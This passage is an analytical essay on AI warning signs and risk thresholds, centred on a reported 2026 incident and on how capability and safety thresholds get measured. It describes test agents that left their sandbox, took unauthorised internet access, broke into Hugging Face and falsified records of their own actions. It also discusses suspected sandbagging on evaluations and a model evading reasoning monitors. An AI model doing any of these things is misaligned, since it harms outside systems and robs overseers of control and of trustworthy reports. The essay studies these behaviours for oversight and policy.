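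The essay's argument is strongest against plans that wait for a signal before starting work. Suppose again that researchers gain 8 percentage points of readiness a year and that the cliff comes in year eight. If they start now, they have a 64% chance of being ready. If they wait for a clear signal that has an even chance of appearing, and that would come three years before the cliff, their chance is 12%. If risk accumulates instead, starting late is much worse than starting now but still helps.

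This doesn't refute Ord's case for doing some work later, because his plan begins with useful work now, and the rest can start on a set date or when a measurement reaches a set level. Yudkowsky objects to people who say "later" every year. He suggests that anyone who means it should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best alignment scheme they can, and publish it even if it isn't good enough.

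Grace adds that people build fire alarms, and could build one for AI. They would choose a measurable result in advance, agree what precautions should follow, and give somebody the authority to insist on them. Because they had agreed on the rule long before an emergency, they could follow it without looking frightened. Yudkowsky doubted that any two people would propose the same alarm, or could say how much time would remain after it went off. But the chosen result only has to come early enough, like the engineer's weight limit on the old bridge, and needn't mark the exact point of danger. The alarm works only if the people who agreed to the precautions still take them.

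## A test of the argument: the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that can take many actions in a row, such as writing programs or browsing the web, with little human help. The break-in was alarming, public and survivable, so it is a reasonable test of whether such an accident makes people agree about the danger.

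### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without some of the safeguards that protect its public products, to see what the models could do. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer sealed off from everything else. Instead, the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol.

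OpenAI let two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

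The agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face was fairly mundane. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked. Some of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject answers found in the wrong way. The scorer didn't check how answers were found, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

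When OpenAI noticed the failure, it could still stop the tests and lock the research model away, so in Yudkowsky and Soares's terms the failure came "before" the gap.

### Earlier signs

OpenAI's monitoring didn't expose the agents until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. But OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. According to the company's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal software store, and advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the store out of service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had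 a new message board the next day.

This resembles Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment, in which students took smoke for steam. Staff expect to see behaviour that looks like hacking in a test of hacking ability, so they could easily have taken a real danger for part of the test. OpenAI also repaired particular faults and carried on, which fits what Yudkowsky called the law of continued failure. OpenAI gives a less psychological explanation, saying that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. If so, only one team understood the warning, and it couldn't create common knowledge even inside the company.

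OpenAI has since built something close to the alarm that Grace proposed. Its monitoring system now pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company still has to follow the rule when a pause is expensive.

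### From disclosure to calls for a slowdown

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build better ones. They didn't ask for a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported the request and described it as preparation for future coordination (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By September, more than 1,300 people had signed the letter, according to Fortune (2026).

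The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

Some companies did hold back for a while. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. Anthropic also paused some training after its own models took unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests. But Fortune noted that both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

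In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

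Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined them in mid-September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident. He conceded that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

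Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

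Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities out of public products. Keeping abilities out of products would do little about accidents like the one at Hugging Face, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of the trouble.

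Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In China, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Although Trump refused to slow the industry as a whole, US officials had already restrained individual models. By late July, Fortune (2026) reported, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials reviewed its abilities.

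### The second essay

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for legislation. He wanted regulators to be able to block unsafe training or deployment, and he wanted the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also argued that people's choices change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

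Anthropic adopted a weaker, 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay, and that the company had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

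Critics wanted more than Amodei proposed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, whereas Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that federal law should let states go further, but thought that even the safety standards Anthropic holds up as an example were badly inadequate.

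### The dispute over "rogue"

Many news reports in July said that OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought this was misleading. According to Common Dreams, she argued the day after the disclosure that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, in a system that was doing an assigned task with access its developers had given it. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. Theo Bearman, a former UK government adviser on AI regulation, called the incident "a quintessential warning shot". OpenAI later also called it a warning shot, for itself and for the world.

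Good evidence supports Khlaaf's point about containment. OpenAI hadn't applied its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, to this test. It later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

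Poor containment explains only part of what happened. Some agents wrote that an attack on Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and then took part anyway. One waited until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to join. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

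None of this requires malice or a desire for power, but a model that learned the wrong lesson from a faulty reward function is still misaligned. Khlaaf's diagnosis is therefore closer to OpenAI's than the dispute over the word "rogue" suggests. Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also objects to the word but takes the incidents seriously. It describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake human identities to get malicious code into a public software project. Such incidents make it harder to blame the problem on one careless company.

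Some sceptics went further than the evidence allows. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) wrote that the agents had coordinated as instructed, but METR found that OpenAI meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. The claim may be partly right, since OpenAI suspects that the behaviour spread from other training in which it does let agents work together.

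Higgins was more convincing about the limits of METR's investigation. OpenAI chose the questions, excluded its own safeguards and response from the scope, and could redact information that wasn't public. The investigators spent six days on site and had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. They took no payment and stood by their conclusions, but the public still depends largely on OpenAI, the company responsible, to know what happened.

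Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous and hard to control when harm is spectacular, but as a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. Both descriptions move responsibility away from the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who had compared AI to ordinary technologies in 2025, partly changed their minds. They accepted that companies had been worse at basic controls, and agents better at exploiting weak ones, than they had expected. But according to The Indian Express's summary of their new essay, they didn't think people were losing control, because the agents were still trying to do assigned tasks, humans could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own.

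On this reading, the case for slowing AI development would become much stronger if agents began to defeat serious attempts to control them. This condition is sensible, but people may disagree about whether a given incident meets it. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and believed it would hold, and it now looks inadequate partly because the agents got out. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably add that nobody might be able to correct the first system that defeats a serious attempt.

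### Yudkowsky's prediction and Grace's

No event in these months worked like the alarm in Yudkowsky's essay. People kept arguing about what the signs meant, as he had expected. One commentator saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages, while Higgins saw a badly restricted test. Amodei wanted to slow down after the incident, but Trump did not.

But embarrassment kept fewer people quiet than his account might suggest. In akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 of the first 1,134 signatories gave their names. The other 267, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous, so speaking openly probably still seemed risky to some of them. Once the heads of three leading companies had publicly backed a slower pace, their employees could say the same with much less fear of looking foolish. This is something like common knowledge, though only within a small group.

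Concern seems to have spread more the way Grace described. Employees signed first, then a chief scientist and several chief executives spoke up, and by November one of those executives was proposing laws. Amodei and the state lawmakers also used the incidents to back up their own judgement, which is how Grace thought people could use an alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted some of what the evidence suggested without joining the other side, much as Grace hopes people will.

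Neither account adequately addresses the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who leaves a burning building is safer whatever the others do, but an AI company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so its leaders could be fully convinced of the danger and keep racing. Suppose a company would slow down only if it were at least 80% sure that its rival was doing the same. If it is only 50% sure, it carries on. Outside evaluators who raised its confidence to 90% would change its decision, even if nobody became more worried about AI. This is a good reason for Amodei to start with evaluators, whom he considers the key to checking whether companies keep their commitments.

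It is also hard to tell how much the incident caused. The open letter was about automated AI development, which was also the first of Amodei's two reasons, and Anthropic's delay in November was not prompted by an incident. Commercial motives are another possibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. Restraint is weaker evidence of alarm if it costs a company little. But Altman supported a slower pace while, by Karpf's account, his company was behind.

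Nobody can know whether the letter or the essays would have appeared without the break-in. The incident was also mild, and one that killed people or emptied bank accounts might have prompted a stronger response from governments. Most importantly, the two predictions overlap, since neither Yudkowsky nor Grace expected one event to convince everybody.

Whether gradual concern is enough depends on how much time there is. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, agents able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. By the end of November 2026, he had an outline for legislation and a delay of at least six weeks at one company, about a ninth of the extra year he hoped for. That is far too little if his estimate is right, but a respectable start if such agents are ten years away. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the incident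 was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

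## What capability measurements show about thresholds

Judging whether agents able to take over the internet are six months or ten years away depends partly on measurement. No test measures that ability directly, so researchers track abilities that seem related and argue about what the results imply. In 2026, the results seemed at first to conflict. A broad index of AI ability kept rising at about the same speed as in the year before, while the best score on one new test rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

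### A steady index and a sudden test

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it, estimates how hard each test is by comparing the scores of models that took several of them. If models that score 90% on one test score only 30% on another, the second test is harder. Models that do well on hard tests get a higher index value. Epoch AI can therefore use the scale to compare a new model with a much older one, even when the old tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart.

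The top score has risen at a roughly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models that don't do this improved by only 6 points a year, so one change of method seems to have more than doubled the pace. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have missed this speedup.

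The sudden result came from a test that the ARC Prize Foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To check that nobody could pass the first level by luck, the designers had a program press buttons at random for up to a million steps.

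ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score depends on the square of the ratio between the two. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

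When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. Scores were measured against the second-best human run. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this baseline depended too much on luck, and ARC Prize soon replaced it with one more typical of ordinary players. Under the revised scoring, the best launch result was about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

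### Why both can be true

Epoch AI links its index to each benchmark with an S-shaped curve. If I is a model's index value, d is the difficulty of the test and s is the steepness of the curve, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(I − d)))

The table shows two invented tests with a difficulty of 160, one with a steep curve (s = 0.5) and the other with a shallow one (s = 0.1).

| Index value | Score on the steep test | Score on the shallow test |
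|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1% | 27% |
| 155 | 8% | 38% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 165 | 92% | 62% |
| 170 | 99% | 73% |

At 14 points a year, a model line would go from 8% to 92% on the steep test in less than nine months. In the same time, and at the same pace of progress, its score on the shallow test would rise from 38% to 62%.

How steeply benchmark scores rise depends partly on the choice of questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to progress near that level and detects almost none elsewhere. If their difficulty varies, the test covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so its measurements are noisier.

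The same effect can come from the length of a task rather than the design of a test. Suppose a task has 50 steps and every one has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). If each generation of models makes roughly a third as many errors as the last, the error rate per step falls from 10% to 3%, 1% and 0.3%, and success on the whole task rises from 0.5% to about 22%, 60% and 86%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't fix them. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes could manage with lower reliability per step.

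ARC-AGI-3 is partly like this, because a player who misunderstands the early levels will struggle with the later ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "binary-like pattern" in which a model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that AI would at first need far more actions than people to solve games. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

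Astra's 62.7% also depends on how ARC Prize ran the test. The score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way and lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. On that harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. It scored 99.9% on a different harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. ARC Prize still called Astra "a noticeable step-function change". The Standard figures are the fair ones for comparing companies, but the gap between the two harnesses matters for safety, because a developer who tests a model with plain software may conclude that it lacks an ability that somebody with better software could easily bring out.

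### How much the index hides

A straight line on the index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The distance between two index values depends on the statistical model, so with a different model the same data could curve up or down.

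A single score also averages over uneven abilities. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities. In its results for the summer of 2026, AI had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and was reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic work, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This fits Barak's expectation that AI will pass people at different skills at different times. The dates are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the statistical model settled on a different placement of the human groups.

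High scores may not carry over to ordinary work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is somewhat reassuring and a reason not to read too much into a benchmark, although work below that standard can still be enough for an attacker.

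### The debate about emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If models improved this way, nobody could predict a dangerous ability by testing the previous model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, if an answer counts only when every digit is right, accuracy stays near zero and then shoots up as models get larger. When they measured how close each answer was to the correct one, performance across the same models improved smoothly.

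Later work indicates that some jumps in capability probably aren't artefacts of the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth metrics.

The 2023 reply was good news for forecasting, since a smoother metric might reveal progress toward an ability earlier. It is less reassuring about the consequences, because some kinds of success are all-or-nothing. An attacker who has seven of a password's eight characters right still can't log in. A smooth metric can show that the attacker is getting closer, but the account's owner will still notice a sudden change.

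### When the tasks run out

METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research, gives the same tasks to the model, and finds where a fitted curve of success against task length crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may not work for that long.

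This works only if the collection includes plenty of tasks too long for the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger collection as "now nearly saturated". METR later tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, just 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

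Five tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task has a 37.5% chance of passing either at least four of the five or at most one, which would make it look much better or much worse than it is.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, a normal working week. A model with METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours might have passed that threshold or might be far below it. If horizons double every four months, roughly the pace that several groups estimated in 2026, that interval covers about eleven months of progress. A developer could therefore pass a clearly defined threshold without any measurement clearly showing it.

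METR can fix this with longer tasks, but timing one person on each of 100 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and models keep improving in the meantime. For a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR gave a qualitative judgment that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, though it was uncertain. Mowshowitz, who quotes this judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought METR had too few tests to base it on.

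### OpenAI and the Critical level

Laboratories can't wait for perfect measurements, because their safety policies require them to say which thresholds a model has reached. The highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is called Critical. In early August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called Astra the company's first Critical-rated cybersecurity model. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026).

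The September date is when OpenAI made a decision. The company had already restricted work on Astra in August because it suspected the model was dangerous, and it later turned that suspicion into a finding. The standard of proof can change the date a great deal. Suppose evaluators are 5% confident that one model has passed a threshold, and 30%, 60% and 95% confident about the next three. A company that acts once it can't rule out the danger, say at 10%, will act on the second model. One that acts when the danger is more likely than not will act on the third, and one that wants near certainty will wait for the fourth.

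The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Astra but did much better in a test on recently disclosed weaknesses in Chrome and its V8 engine. It ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). No model solved the 15 hardest challenges set by the security firm Irregular, so a Critical rating doesn't mean that a model can break into everything. Mowshowitz suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI may need another level above Critical.

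OpenAI also gave different ratings to two models it released together in November. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI, but the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of that rating. Yet the two scored very close together on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. Other tests separated them more clearly, including one that measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mowshowitz saw a huge jump on that test and took it as a sign of how quickly AI goes from not very helpful to very helpful.

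All of these ratings assume that the model performs as well as it can. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress, but an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognised the evaluation and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Differences between the tests could also explain the conflicting results. If Mowshowitz is right, though, measured ability could stay flat while real ability passed a threshold, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

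### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines them roughly as follows:

- CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.
- CB-2: the model could in effect replace the rare experts whose absence limits the development of new weapons.

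Anthropic judged that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this view "with some uncertainty".

In November, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, partly on the basis of exercises with teams of experts. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have changed it, so each small improvement can look tolerable compared with the last. He doubts this method would detect when a model crosses the threshold.

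The threshold for AI research looks more exact because it includes a number. Anthropic asks whether AI has doubled the speed of its progress. But researchers mean different things by a doubling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that AI speeds up labour fourfold if a company would be just as happy to give up AI and have every employee work four times as fast. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI can't produce on demand. If progress rose only with the square root of labour, doubling it would take a fourfold speed-up of labour.

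Estimates of the speed-up have varied with the method. Anthropic's first evidence in 2026 included a survey of its own staff, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey was too small and coarse to be of much use in judging the overall risk. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming code quality had not changed, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

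By November the estimates were close to the threshold. Anthropic's central figure for Mythos 5.2 was a speed-up of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted the estimate 100 times, 32 results were 2 or more. In a report published days earlier, METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 and possibly as high as 3, though for a different internal model. Anthropic still concluded in the system card that Mythos 5.2 didn't double its progress. Mowshowitz called this gaslighting, because nobody could rule out a doubling from those figures. He also thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately made the released model worse at AI research to stay under the threshold. His only evidence is that an earlier version was stronger, which might have other explanations.

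Anthropic released the model on 9 November. The next day, in an update to the documents for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" enough acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. So it passed its most precisely worded threshold because of a forecast, while its measurement of the current model was still just below 2.

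Anthropic had previously described its progress on its own version of the Epoch index as a one-time jump. With more models on the chart, the same system card reported that Anthropic now thought a lasting change in slope fit better. The first high score is consistent with either explanation, and only later scores can distinguish them. Mowshowitz raises a more mundane possibility, that Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI on the tests that make up the index.

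### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

A threshold can work like the alarm Grace proposed if people have agreed what to do when a model reaches it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include such an agreement, a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards weren't adequate for what its models could do.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite that dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the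 incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The reasoning is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma described in the employees' letter, and a pledge that a company would break under pressure may be worth little anyway. But the change removes the part of the policy that made a threshold resemble a deadline, which was the commitment to stop development there if safeguards were unfinished. A company in a tight race can now pass the threshold and report that it has done so. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did in November when it delayed pretraining its next model.

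### From measured ability to danger

Steady progress on a capability index can't rule out an abrupt change in danger. A takeover attempt would probably need many steps to go right in a row, like the 50-step task, where the same steady fall in errors raised the success rate from 0.5% to 60% in two generations. The danger also depends on things that no capability test measures, such as how well companies guard their computers and whether the model would try to cause harm. The threshold effects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe could make the change more abrupt, but the arithmetic of long tasks is enough to produce an abrupt change without them.

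A test score can jump without a matching jump in danger. ARC-AGI-3 consists of harmless puzzles with fixed rules, and ARC Prize says that Astra's result isn't proof of AGI. There was also some warning of the rise. The 30% score in July came about six weeks before Astra's, so people who tested every new model saw an intermediate score. Whether six weeks' warning is useful depends on what they had prepared.

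Because the measurements are uncertain, a developer has to decide how to act when a model is near a threshold. With Anthropic's November figures, a rule to act when the top of the interval reaches 2 would already have applied to Mythos 5.2. A rule to act when the bottom of the interval reaches 2 would not apply until the central estimate was about 2.3, if the interval kept its relative width. The first rule will sometimes lead the developer to act unnecessarily, but that mistake is easier to correct than noticing too late that a model has crossed the threshold.

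## Opportunities for oversight and law that narrow by degrees

Some choices about AI get harder to reverse the longer people live with them, whereas a developer that holds back a model unnecessarily can release it a month later. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is a closing window, an opportunity to reduce risk that shrinks over time without a definite end date.

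*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many exceptions to the dilemma that a law comes either too early or too late. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up. Regulators could catch up partly because they understood how the pollution caused harm, and partly because the damage came slowly enough for the delay to be tolerable. Nuclear reactors were harder to understand, but a small number of competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add several layers of protection. The article puts AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many activities that regulators can easily write rules for the wrong ones.

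An invented example combines the two halves of the dilemma. Suppose the chance that lawmakers know which harm to prevent starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points a year, while the chance that they can still impose a remedy starts at 90% and falls at the same rate. If the two are independent, the chance of an effective law is 9% today, 21% in two years, 25% in four, 21% in six and 9% in eight. Waiting improves the chance for the first four years, and acting a year before or after the peak lowers it by only one percentage point.

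Collingridge thought control was possible, and Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. In the example, measures that halved the yearly loss of control would raise the chance of an effective law in year eight from 9% to 45%.

### Readable reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitors, like those OpenAI did not use in its July test, work only if a model writes out its reasoning in a form they can read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such readable reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to see what a model intends, and that they could easily lose this chance. The paper's many authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR.

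The text that models write while reasoning is informative because they need it for hard problems. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before producing the next piece of text. On a long problem, the model has to store intermediate results in the text, much as a person doing long division writes down the remainders. Because models first learn from human writing, people can usually read what the models write. On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning even when it may not need to. Korbak and colleagues consider the text less reliable when it comes from habit rather than need, but even the habit has been useful. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack".

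Several changes could make a model's reasoning notes less useful for oversight. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't specifically encourage readable notes, and training that grades the notes may teach the model to write what scores well. Either kind of training could reduce readability gradually, while a new design that does more of its reasoning internally could remove much of it at once.

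Fourteen months after the paper came out, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newer model has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

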